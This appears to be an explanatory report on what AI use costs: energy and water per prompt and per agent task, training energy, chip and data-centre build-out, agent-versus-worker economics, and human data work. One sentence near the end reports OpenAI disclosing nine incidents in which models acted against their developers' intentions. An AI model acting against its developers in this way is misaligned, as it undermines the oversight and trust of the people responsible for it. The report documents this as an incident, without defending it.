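The estimates also include allowances for cooling, networking and spare capacity. An output token takes more energy than an input token because the model produces output one token at a time. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (Bistline, Ulissi and colleagues, 2026) suggests 0.32 Wh per 1,000 input tokens and 0.96 Wh per 1,000 output tokens for large, efficient data centres. At those rates, an exchange with 375 input tokens and 125 output tokens would use 0.12 Wh for the input and 0.12 Wh for the output, or 0.24 Wh in total.

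Batching, or handling many requests together, greatly reduces the time per token because the server can fetch the model's weights from memory once and use them for every request in the batch. But each request needs its own cache of intermediate results, so the server can handle fewer requests at a time when conversations are long.

Long inputs also take more computing per token, because the model relates each token to the ones before it. *Electricity use of AI coding agents* (Couch, 2026) cites Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. A reply of about 400 words takes 0.3 Wh for a short question, 2.5 Wh for a question with 10,000 tokens of input, and 40 Wh for one with 100,000 tokens. Energy use rises sixteenfold between the last two, although the input is only ten times as long.

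### Why published figures differ

The estimates differ partly because they include different things. Using Google's own data, Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median prompt uses 0.24 Wh. Their estimate falls to 0.10 Wh if they count only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

Test conditions can matter even more. Many public benchmarks run one request at a time, while commercial services process requests in batches. Research cited by Bistline and colleagues found that such tests overstate energy use by 4 to 20 times. Bistline's *An open framework for AI emissions measurement* estimates the yearly emissions from a hypothetical company's AI use at 54 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent using a common benchmark, but three to four tonnes using the most detailed data.

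Some estimates also start from poor assumptions. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) assumes 0.05 Wh per token, or 1,000 Wh for a request with 20,000 tokens. That is roughly 100 times what Bistline and colleagues' factors imply, so it is almost certainly much too high. *DocDjinn* (2026) estimates 113 kWh for 533 million tokens, or about 4 Wh for the same request.

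### What an agent uses

In *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, August 2026), climate scientist Zeke Hausfather estimates that he used about 170 kilowatt-hours over eight weeks of working with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. He typed 1,138 prompts, which led to about 14,000 model calls and 3.2 billion tokens, so his estimate works out to about 150 watt-hours per prompt.

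Only 0.4% of the tokens were output. About 96% were "cache reads", in which the model reuses stored results for text it has already processed. An agent that takes 12 steps rereads its growing record of the job at each step. Nobody outside the companies knows how much energy a cache read takes. Hausfather assumed 10% of the energy of a new input token, because Anthropic charges 10% of the price. At that rate, cache reads account for roughly two-thirds of the electricity. His full range runs from about 60 Wh per prompt, if a cache read takes 1% of the energy, to about 290 Wh, if it takes 25%.

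Hausfather's range may be too narrow, because his main method uses Bistline and colleagues' energy factors. They derived those factors from Google's 0.24 Wh figure by assuming that the median prompt has about 500 tokens, a number Google did not publish. If the true number were 1,000, the factors would halve and his estimate would fall to about 75 Wh. His two other methods gave results within his range, but they rely on prices and outside estimates.

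| Task | Energy | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt, May 2025 | 0.24 Wh | Measured by Google |
| Average ChatGPT query, 2025 | 0.34 Wh | Stated by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, without a method |
| Couch's median coding session | 41 Wh | Inferred from token counts and prices |
| Hausfather's average agent prompt | 150 Wh (60 to 290) | Inferred from token counts |
| Agent workflow with 5 to 50 model calls, from Bistline and colleagues | 50 to 500 Wh | Derived from a chatbot figure and a benchmark |

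The last range, which Hausfather quotes, works out to about 10 Wh per model call, close to his own figure of about 12 Wh. Both estimates build on figures for chatbots, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

Hausfather's median session used about 600 Wh, almost 15 times as much as Couch's, mostly because Hausfather's sessions involved more work. They used around ten million tokens and often involved several agents, while Couch's median was 592,000 tokens. Per token, the two estimates are within about 15% of each other.

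No AI company appears to have published a metered figure for an agent task. In November 2026, Garland and Heneghan still had only single-query figures to compare with their model, from Google, OpenAI and Microsoft Research (a median of 0.31 Wh). Google's measurement is now a year and a half old, so it may be a poor guide to current models.

### 150 Wh in human terms

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so 150 Wh would power one for 7.5 hours. But the rest of the body needs energy too, and a worker also uses a computer, a home and a share of everything else that runs on electricity. The comparison depends greatly on which of these it includes.

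The table's figures for household and Indian electricity come from *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models* (Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2024). Its figure for the laptop's power comes from *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI* (Tomlinson, Black and colleagues, 2024).

| What to count | Average power | How long 150 Wh lasts | Question it answers |
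|---|---|---|---|
| Brain | 20 W | 7.5 hours | How efficient is the brain as a computer? |
| Whole body | 100 W | 1.5 hours | How much food energy does a person use while working? |
| Laptop | 75 W | 2 hours | How much electricity would a person save by leaving the task to an agent? |
| Household electricity per American | about 500 W | 18 minutes | How much electricity does a worker's home life use in the same time? |
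| All US electricity per person | about 1,450 W | 6 minutes | How large is the task beside an American's share of the whole economy's electricity? |
| All Indian electricity per person | about 160 W | 56 minutes | The same question for India |

For someone deciding whether to use an agent today, the best comparison is with the energy their laptop uses. Their brain and body use almost the same energy whether they write a program or watch an agent write it. Their fridge also keeps running either way, as do the factories and street lights counted in the national figure. Including these other uses makes more sense when asking how much of society's energy supports a given kind of work.

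Altman has argued for counting energy differently. Business Today's *It takes a lot of energy to train a human too* (2026) quotes him as saying that training a person takes "20 years of life and all of the food you eat". At 100 watts, 20 years of food comes to about 17,500 kilowatt-hours. Spread over 70,000 hours of working life, that adds 250 watt-hours to each hour, more than twice what the body uses in that hour. Altman considers it fairer to compare the energy a trained model and a trained person use to answer one question, leaving out the energy used to train either.

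Whether the person or the agent uses less energy also depends on how long the person would take, which Hausfather's logs do not record. A forum post, *AI energy forecasts may be missing large scale inference*, suggests that some current agents for analysis and programming use from the low millions to the low tens of millions of tokens to do the work a person does in one workday. If that means 3 to 30 million tokens, the agent would use about 160 to 1,600 Wh at Hausfather's average of 53 Wh per million tokens.

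In an eight-hour day, a brain uses 160 Wh, a laptop 600 Wh and a body 800 Wh. An American's share of national electricity use over the same period is about 11,600 Wh. On these rough numbers, an agent might use more or less energy than the worker's laptop, but far less than the worker's share of national electricity use. The token estimate is the weakest part of this calculation because it depends on the agent's output being worth a day of someone's work.

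### Studies that compare people and models

In an early comparison from February 2024, Tomlinson and colleagues assumed that a person writes 300 words an hour and attributed to the writer a share of their country's emissions for that time. A 250-word page came to 1,400 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent for an American and 180 grams for an Indian. They estimated 2.2 grams for ChatGPT, mostly from a share of its training emissions, and concluded that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less per page than a person. Their listed inputs for an American and ChatGPT give a ratio of about 640, although the text reports 1,100.

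Ren and colleagues, including Tomlinson, followed in November 2024 with a study that also covered energy and water. They compared the energy Llama-3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, uses to write a 500-word page with the household electricity a person uses in 100 minutes. The model used 20 Wh. An American used 850 Wh, 44 times as much, and an Indian used 66 Wh, 3.4 times as much. Counting all the energy used in the United States, including fuel, would have raised the American ratio to about 860.

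These ratios also depend on which AI system writes the page. At Bistline and colleagues' rate, 667 output tokens would take about 0.6 Wh, and the American ratio would be more than 1,300. If an agent used 150 Wh to write the page, the American ratio would be less than six, and the Indian writer would use less than half as much energy as the agent. Ren and colleagues warned that larger models might use more energy than people, especially people in India.

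AI may compare less favourably with people on software than on prose. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) mentions earlier research by its author's team, which found that using language models was likely to produce about ten times the emissions of manual development on comparable tasks.

### Quality, retries and checking

The two writing studies assume that the model's page is good enough. Tomlinson and colleagues state this, while Ren and colleagues compare resources without judging quality. This assumption is reasonable for a routine page but much harder to defend for the kind of work Epoch AI tested, where its staff would have rejected or revised every output.

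Failed attempts also use energy, so *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) proposes dividing total energy by the number of successes. One model, Mistral Small 24B, finished every task but got 76% of them right, so each success took about 1.3 times as much energy as each attempt. An agent that uses 150 Wh per attempt and succeeds half the time would use 300 Wh per success. If it always fails a particular task, the energy per success has no limit.

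Human checking can greatly increase the emissions attributed to AI-written text. Tomlinson and colleagues calculate that an American who spends a minute writing a prompt and waiting for the reply accounts for 30 grams of emissions, about 15 times as much as the AI. They left revision out because people revise both kinds of text. But if the model's page needed ten more minutes of checking than a person's, the total would rise to about 320 grams, and the model's advantage over the human writer would shrink from several hundredfold to about fourfold. By this accounting, the result depends mainly on how much human time the model saves.

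The most serious objection is that the person uses energy whether or not they do the task. When a model writes the page, the writer's household electricity doesn't fall by 850 Wh. Ren and colleagues reply that an employer effectively rents part of a worker's life, so the worker's footprint during those hours belongs to the job. This is a fair way to divide up existing energy use, but it doesn't show that switching to AI would reduce the total. Whether it would depends on what people do with the time they save. If they use it to produce something else, total energy use will probably rise.

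Counting only the laptop's electricity gives the model a smaller but more practical advantage. A 75-watt laptop running for 100 minutes would use 125 Wh, about six times as much as Llama-3-70B in Ren and colleagues' study. A short chatbot reply therefore saves energy if it really replaces an hour or more at a computer, while a 150 Wh agent run has to replace more than two hours of laptop use to save energy.

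### Water

Elsworth and colleagues estimate that the median Gemini prompt consumes 0.26 millilitres of water, or about five drops. This figure covers water evaporated to cool Google's data centres, but not water used to generate the electricity. Ren and colleagues give a US average of 3.14 litres per kilowatt-hour for power generation, which would add about 0.75 millilitres, for a total of roughly one millilitre. At the same rates, a 150 Wh agent prompt would consume about 0.6 litres.

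Other published figures for water use, which cover different models and activities, are much higher. One is 45 millilitres for a 400-token reply from the French company Mistral's assistant. Local conditions matter more for water than for carbon, because a litre evaporated in a dry region can do more harm than in a wet one. Air cooling saves water but generally uses more electricity.

### Efficiency and longer tasks

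The energy needed for a given AI task has fallen quickly. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, which implies that the median prompt used about 8 Wh in May 2024. They attribute a 23-fold reduction to better models and a further 1.4-fold reduction to busier machines. Some of the reduction may come from moving typical prompts to smaller models. The energy efficiency of chips is improving more slowly, doubling about every two years, according to Epoch AI data that Hausfather cites.

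Tokens per task have grown even faster for people who have moved from chatbots to agents. Hausfather's average agent prompt uses 150 Wh, about 600 times as much energy as the median Gemini prompt in 2025 and nearly 20 times as much as the median in 2024. The comparison is uneven because it compares one heavy user's average with a median, and because an agent prompt usually gets far more done. Still, no efficiency gain reported so far would offset such a large change in use.

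Total spending can also rise as tokens get cheaper. *Energy per Successful Goal* reports that Uber's price per token halved over a year while its token use grew by 450%, so its bill would have risen to about 2.75 times what it was. The Jevons paradox occurs when greater efficiency makes something so much cheaper that total use rises. Data centres' total electricity demand is rising too, though AI is only part of the reason.

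Some of the growth in token use is avoidable. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tested eight models on programming tasks and found that runs of the same task could differ 30-fold in tokens. Accuracy was often highest at a moderate cost rather than in the longest runs. *Engineering Sustainable Agents* (2026) likewise found that more elaborate agent set-ups generally used more energy but rarely performed better overall.

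Users can avoid some of this waste by giving simple jobs to smaller models, which Hausfather estimates use five to seven times less energy per token. Developers can also limit how much reasoning a model writes. On the easy questions that Kelly and colleagues set, Gemini 4 Neon did as well with about 800 tokens of reasoning as with almost 10,000. At Bistline and colleagues' rate of energy use per output token, the shorter reasoning would use about 0.8 Wh per question instead of 9.5 Wh.

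## What do training and running a model cost in data, chips and money?

The energy figures in the previous section leave out training, which a developer has to finish before anyone can use the model. Training also takes an enormous amount of text and many chips, which now cost so much that central banks are worried.

### A child's words and a model's tokens

The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) trained its open-weight model V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens, or roughly 25 trillion words at about three-quarters of an English word per token. That is about 250,000 times the roughly 100 million words a child has heard by the age of 13, according to the estimate behind BabyLM, a yearly competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text.

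This ratio compares how much each took in, not how much each needed to learn the same thing. V4-Pro can write software and answer questions about medicine in several languages, which no 13-year-old can do. A fairer test trains a model on as many words as a child gets and compares what the two have learned. BabyLM's main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller track 10 million. The standard training set mixes transcripts of conversations with children, film subtitles, children's stories and simple encyclopedia articles.

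### What a child-sized training set teaches

The best-known test in the competition, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "the dogs near the gate bark" and "the dogs near the gate barks". A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reviews the results of the first three rounds and some related experiments. The best model scored 81% when trained on 10 million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. One person scores close to 90%, and the pooled answers of several people score 96%.

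A model can therefore learn much of English grammar from about as many words as a child encounters, and it learns most of this from the first 10 million. Training on ten times as much text removed only about a quarter of the remaining errors. Most of the models also had an advantage over children, because they went through the same text three to ten times.

Small models do much worse on constructions that are rare in everyday speech. To turn "the boy who is tall can run" into a question, an English speaker moves the second auxiliary verb to the front, giving "can the boy who is tall run?" A learner that went by word order alone would move the first one and get "is the boy who tall can run?" On tests of question formation, small models barely beat chance, and training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million did not help. Children have adult-like grammar by about the age of five, after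 hearing some 50 million words.

*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most complete results for a single round. Some of the small models came close to a 70-billion-weight Llama model on BLiMP, but all of them scored below people on a set of language-understanding tasks. The organisers entered the previous year's winner as a baseline, and it scored highest in the 100-million-word track, averaging 63.0 on the language tasks against 58.4 for the best new entry. Only four teams competed in that track, so this is weak evidence that progress has stalled.

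The small models also could not reliably learn a task from examples in the prompt, which large models do routinely. Charpentier and colleagues cite research that found the mechanism behind this ability appearing only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. More text evidently gives a model new ways to learn as well as more facts.

Better designs may narrow the gap. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) describes a model that ranked 6th of 55 in the 100-million-word track of the 2026 round when the paper was written. The work builds on the finding that seven-month-old infants who hear a pattern such as ABA or ABB in one set of syllables soon recognise it in new syllables. The model processes the relations between words partly separately from the words themselves. In controlled comparisons on 10 million words, this change improved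 the model's grammar more than a new training objective did.

### Evolution, sight and touch

One reply draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who argued that children must be born with constraints on which grammars they consider, because the speech they hear is consistent with many different ones. Evolution would have supplied those constraints, so part of a child's "training" would have taken place before birth.

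The genome cannot hold much knowledge about the world. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, while V4-Pro's training text would fill about 130 terabytes at four bytes per token. But 750 megabytes is ample room for a learning method that could greatly reduce the amount of text a child needs. BabyLM has not settled whether people have such a method specifically for language. Bazin and colleagues point out that neither the small models' failures nor their partial successes prove whether innate rules of grammar are necessary.

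Children also learn through their senses. A common estimate is that the eyes send the brain about 10 million bits a second. At that rate, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day receives about 100 terabytes by the age of five, which is close to the size of V4-Pro's text. A child can also drop a cup to see what happens, and hears most words while someone points, looks or gestures.

But raw volume is a poor measure of useful information, because most of what the eyes send repeats what they sent a moment before. Blind children learn to speak fluently, so sight cannot be essential for grammar. Adding pictures has not helped the small models either. In the third BabyLM round, the best baseline trained on both text and captioned images averaged 55.8 on the language tasks, compared with 63.0 for the best text-only baseline. This is weak evidence about children, since a caption under a photograph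 is a poor substitute for a parent naming what a child is looking at. The image models also had less ordinary text, and the form in which the organisers supplied the image data may have lowered their scores.

The comparison therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that current training methods need far more text than people do to learn the same grammar. Developers can usually make up for this by collecting more text, but *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) cites an estimate that leading models are approaching the limit of publicly available text. The inefficiency matters most for skills with few written examples.

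### The energy of a training run

Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity to train Grok 4, which it released in July 2025. The figure is approximate because Epoch AI started from known details of the previous model, Grok 3, and assumed how much xAI had scaled up. A human body uses about 17,500 kilowatt-hours of energy in 20 years (see the previous section), so the training run used about as much energy as 17,700 human bodies use in that time.

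The figures for the same run look very different when divided among its users. Pirrone and colleagues report that ChatGPT had 557 million monthly users in mid-2025. Grok has fewer users, so the table also includes a hypothetical service with 30 million.

| How to divide 310 GWh | Result |
|---|---|
| By the energy one body uses in 20 years | 17,700 people |
| By an American's share of all US energy over 20 years | 200 people |
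| Among 30 million users | 10 kWh each, or four days of one body's energy |
| Among 557 million users | 0.56 kWh each, or under six hours of one body's energy |

The second row uses Epoch AI's comparison of the run's energy use to that of a town of 4,000 Americans over a year. That is 77,500 kWh per person, so the town's total must include fuel for cars, heating and industry as well as electricity.

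The two ways of dividing give different results because developers can copy a trained model, whereas each new doctor or programmer has to learn from the beginning. Training one model takes thousands of times as much energy as raising one human body, so it looks very inefficient as a way to produce a single skilled worker. But once the model is trained, the same weights can serve everyone, and the training energy per user falls as the number of users grows. The first division is relevant to how efficiently a system learns, and the second to how much energy society spends per user.

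Both leave out a lot. According to Epoch AI, AI companies use many times as much computing on experiments, failed ideas and unreleased models as on the final training run. If the total energy were ten times that of the final run, the share for each of 557 million users would rise to 5.6 kWh, still only about as much as a human body uses in two days. Developers also replace their models within months, while a person who trains for 20 years may work for another 40.

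Newer runs probably use more than Grok 4 did. As of 2025, the power needed to train leading models was doubling every year, even though hardware was becoming more efficient, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, forecast that the largest single training runs in 2030 will draw between 4 and 16 gigawatts.

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million. At an illustrative industrial price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would have cost about $22 million, or less than 5% of the total. Most of the rest probably went on chips and the buildings that house them.

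### Chips and data centres

By January 2026, AI companies and their suppliers had bought chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, which draws on company accounts and analysts' estimates. Analysts use the H100, an accelerator from 2022, as a unit of computing power. Together, these chips need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice as much as New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

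The stock is growing fast, though more slowly than in 2023. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold that year and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some signs point to a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Growth can also be uneven from one quarter to the next. Broadcom, which manufactures Google's chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and their combined computing power doubled because the newer chips are more powerful.

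Capacity to run agents has grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing power now supports almost 1.8 times as much agent work. A likely reason is that newer chips also have faster memory and better connections between them, which help agents but are not counted in raw computing capacity.

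The largest data centres now use as much electricity as a big city. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives these estimates for November 2026:

| Site | Power for computing equipment now | Planned |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | not among the five largest plans |
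| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | not among the three largest now | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. The figures in the table are capacities, and a site does not always run at full power. They also leave out cooling and other overhead, for which Epoch AI normally adds between 20% and 40%. Researchers estimate many of the figures from satellite photographs of cooling equipment, and about four in five estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. The figures for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are so close that their order could easily be wrong. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists Colossus 2 as the largest by computing power.

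If all of New Carlisle's current capacity went to one training run for 90 days, the computing equipment would use about 2,200 GWh, seven times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. But operators often divide a site among many jobs.

Official estimates of electricity use cover all data centres, including those that store photographs and run company websites. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity, and projected about 945 terawatt-hours for 2030. AI chips that draw 10 gigawatts around the clock would use 88 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a fifth of the 2024 total. The two figures aren't for exactly the same date, but AI was clearly still the smaller, though fastest-growing, part of data-centre demand.

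### The price of a finished task

A company that considers using an agent usually cares less about gigawatts than about whether the agent is cheaper than an employee. The price of the tokens is only the first part of the answer. Someone also has to check the result, and if it is wrong, someone has to do the job again. If a person redoes every failed job, then on average:

cost with the agent = tokens + checking + (1 − *p*) × cost of a person doing the job

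Here *p* is the agent's chance of success. The agent saves money when

*p* > (tokens + checking) / cost of a person doing the job.

The break-even point is the same when the agent retries until it succeeds, if the attempts are independent and the checker catches every failure.

METR pays its professionals at least $50 an hour, so a software bug that takes a programmer an hour to fix costs at least $50 without an agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fixed 65% of the bugs in Mehta's tests, described earlier. In a separate study of programming agents, Bai and colleagues found that the model used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5, so two million tokens is a plausible total. At Anthropic's launch price of $3 per million input tokens, that comes to about $6. But agents mostly reread stored text, which is billed at a tenth of that price, so the attempt might cost about $1.

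| Time to check the repair | Tokens plus checking | Success rate needed to break even | Average cost at 65% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $10.17 | 20% | $27.67 |
| 15 minutes | $18.50 | 37% | $36.00 |
| 30 minutes | $31.00 | 62% | $48.50 |
| 45 minutes | $43.50 | 87% | $61.00 |

With the same model and token price, the agent saves $14 per bug if checking takes 15 minutes but loses $11 if it takes 45. It breaks even when checking takes slightly more than half an hour.

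These sums assume that the reviewer catches every failure. If the reviewer misses one failure in ten, 3.5% of the jobs will contain an unnoticed error. If each of those errors causes $500 of damage, the average cost with a 15-minute check rises from $36 to about $52, slightly more than the programmer's $50. Programmers also make mistakes that nobody notices, so a full comparison would add the cost of those mistakes to the $50.

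The success rate an agent needs to break even also depends on wages. At $8 an hour, a 15-minute check costs $2, and $6 of tokens would bring the total to $8, so the agent would have to succeed every time to break even. With the discount for stored text, it would need to succeed only about 37% of the time. An agent that saves money in San Francisco may therefore save little or nothing in a country with low wages, depending on how well its developer controls token costs.

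That bill is hard to predict. Bai and colleagues found up to a 30-fold difference in tokens between runs of the same task. With a 15-minute check, the break-even success rate would be 27% for a $1 run and 85% for a $30 run. Task difficulty, as rated by human experts, only weakly predicted how many tokens an agent would use. The models also predicted their own use poorly, with forecasts that were systematically too low and had a correlation of at most 0.39 with the true figures. A firm limit on spending per run is probably more useful than a forecast.

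On longer jobs, an agent can cost less than a person even if it often fails. A week of a person's work costs $2,000 at $50 an hour. If each attempt used $100 of tokens and took a reviewer a full day to check, at a cost of $400, the agent would break even at a success rate of 25%, well below the 50% at which METR measures its time horizons. This holds only if failed attempts do no damage and a day is long enough to find the errors. It is doubtful that a day would be enough for the kind of research report that Epoch AI's staff had to repair.

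### Cheaper tokens, larger bills

According to Epoch AI, the price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Even at the slowest rate, the $6 attempt would cost 67 cents a year later. But with a 15-minute check, the break-even success rate would fall only from 37% to 26%, because the reviewer's time would still cost $12.50. Once tokens are cheap, better models and faster checking save more money than further price cuts do.

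Spending has risen anyway, because people use the savings to attempt more. Bai and colleagues found that agents' programming tasks took about 1,000 times as many tokens as asking a model about code in a chat. If prices fell ninefold each year, it would take just over three years for an agent task to become as cheap as the chat had been. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. A year at that pace would multiply their use by about 4,000, so the doubling can't last long. The growth reflects both more tasks and more tokens per task, and OpenAI's costs are lower than its public prices.

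The developers' bills are growing more slowly, but from a much higher base. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Both are growing faster than the computing power of new chips, so these companies are probably taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI thinks most AI computing power still goes to uses other than frontier models, so their share can keep growing for a while. After that, their computing power can grow only as fast as the total supply.

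### Borrowing to build

Epoch AI estimates that investment in AI hardware and buildings is approaching $1 trillion a year, and says a further acceleration would require dramatic changes in the economy. It expects Colossus 2 alone to cost about $58 billion when complete. Pirrone and colleagues treat four years as the typical life of computing equipment. If all of Colossus 2 lost its value over that time, it would have to earn $14.5 billion a year to recover its cost, before paying for electricity or staff. The true figure is somewhat lower because the buildings and power lines will outlast the chips.

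AI developers cannot pay these costs out of their sales. Pirrone and colleagues calculate that the leading developers invest 48% of four years' revenue each year, or nearly twice their annual revenue. Cloud companies have supplied much of the difference, including $13.8 billion from Microsoft for OpenAI and $8 billion from Amazon for Anthropic. The developers then spend much of their money on computing from the same cloud companies. Because most of the developers were private and published little, Pirrone and colleagues had a language model gather the figures from scattered reports and then checked each one by hand.

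Companies also borrow to pay for AI hardware, and the Bank of England has warned that this borrowing adds to risks in the financial system. Because the cloud companies both invest in the developers and supply them, trouble at one company could easily spread to the others and to their lenders.

A shortage of money has not yet stopped construction. An August 2026 case study by Epoch AI found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to larger data centres. The two assessments are compatible, since lenders can supply plenty of money until they begin to doubt they will be repaid. If they did, existing models would keep running as long as customers covered the cost of electricity and staff, but developers would find it much harder to pay for the next generation of chips.

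## What human work keeps a model accurate and up to date?

An existing model could keep running for years without new chips, but its answers would slowly go out of date because its weights stay fixed after training while laws, prices and software change. To keep a model useful, people regularly write training material, test new versions, look for and correct faults, and supervise agents, although AI now does a growing share of most of these jobs.

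### What search and notes can replace

A search tool deals with the simplest part of the problem. If a tax threshold changes in April, a model can look up the new figure without changing its weights. This works very well when the right information reaches the model. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) asked a small model about invented facts. It got 4% of the answers right without help and 91% with the relevant fact in its prompt.

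Workers learn more than facts on the job. After six months, a bookkeeper knows which suppliers send faulty invoices and which oddities in the accounts are harmless, and may never have written any of it down. An AI agent can save notes, but it has to recognise what is worth saving, find the right note later and reread it every time. Some skills are also hard to teach through examples in a prompt. In a test by Epoch AI, for instance, Claude Fable 5.1 failed to copy a chart style.

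*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared several ways of keeping a model current as new subjects arrived and facts changed. Changing the prompt worked quickly at each stage, but the model did worse on later tasks. Compressing the record of earlier work improved efficiency but did little to help the model learn new tasks. Reinforcement learning during use, which changes the weights, worked best when facts changed, but it was sensitive to errors in the reward.

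### Writing and rating examples

*The politics of artificial intelligence supply chains* (Muldoon, Valdivia and Badger, 2025) uses the term "data work" for preparing training data and evaluating models' output. It cites a 2023 Time magazine report that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama earned less than $2 an hour labelling harmful text for OpenAI.

Much of the newer work requires a degree or professional experience. The people who do it include laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and recent graduates who cannot find other jobs, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026). Mercor, the company behind the APEX tests, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). In January, Fortune (2026) reported about $2 million a day and an average rate of $86 an hour. If that rate still holds, $4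 million pays for about 46,500 hours of work a day, or an average of about 11 hours a week per contractor. That is within the 10 to 20 hours a week advertised in Mercor's *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, a job writing research questions, answers and evaluation materials.

Pay varies widely, even for similar work. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertised to US residents on 4 December 2026.

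| Work | Pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling harmful text in Kenya | under $2 | Muldoon and colleagues |
| Bilingual experts at Mercor | from $10 | Fortune |
| Law, medicine and finance at Volga Partners | $24 | AITraining.jobs |
| Research questions and answers at Mercor | $50 to $60 | Mercor |
| Finance experts at Mercor | up to $150 | Fortune |
| Law, medicine and finance at Surge AI | $300 | AITraining.jobs |

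Workers may earn less than advertised rates suggest, because the work is irregular. Katya, a writer who lost her job in content marketing to AI, told a reporter that her first Mercor project stopped two days after she joined. A few days later, a manager announced its cancellation.

### Practice tasks and marking schemes

The 凤凰网 article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) tells Katya's story and explains why this work has grown. A program can test code but cannot judge whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good, so AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars to write down what good work looks like.

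On Katya's project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, along with an ideal answer and a detailed list of criteria for each. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it. A second model can then use the criteria to mark thousands of attempts, so a few hours of an expert's time can support a lot of training.

Public tests cover only a small part of the economy. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matched 29 of them to official lists of American jobs and found that they covered 924 of 18,797 tasks, or about 5%. The tests covered 29 of 36 occupations in computing and mathematics but only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners. Mercor sells this kind of material, so it has an interest in finding gaps. The count leaves out the private tasks that companies use for training, which may cover much more.

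Models can do some of this work. O'Neill and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 write their invented facts, training examples and test questions, and GPT-5.4-mini graded the answers. Models can do this fairly easily when the right answer follows directly from a stated fact, but it is harder when someone has to decide what a good legal brief should contain. Mercor's daily payments doubled between January and August, which suggests that automation has not yet reduced demand for human experts. However, the company may have taken business from its rivals.

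### Testing and watching for faults

Developers test each new version before release, and AI does part of the checking. At Anthropic, an automated reviewer reads every proposed change to the company's code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers missed and that later caused incidents on the company's website, claude.ai.

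Outsiders also check the conclusions that developers draw from their tests. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that dealt with AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied partly on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR considered weak evidence because of the sample size and the way Anthropic had framed the questions. METR also objected that the report left out the risk of AI speeding up research considerably before fully automating it. A model could probably help with such a review, but a developer's own model would not be independent.

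Some faults appear only later. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed nine incidents of misalignment, in which models acted against their developers' intentions, according to *Last Week in AI #345* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to station evaluators from several outside organisations at the company. They would have about the same access to its systems as its own risk assessors, and their role would include reporting incidents publicly or to others.

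### Corrections and new versions

Providers normally update their models centrally every few weeks or months, according to *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026), but new versions can come sooner. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol on 22 September 2026 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later.

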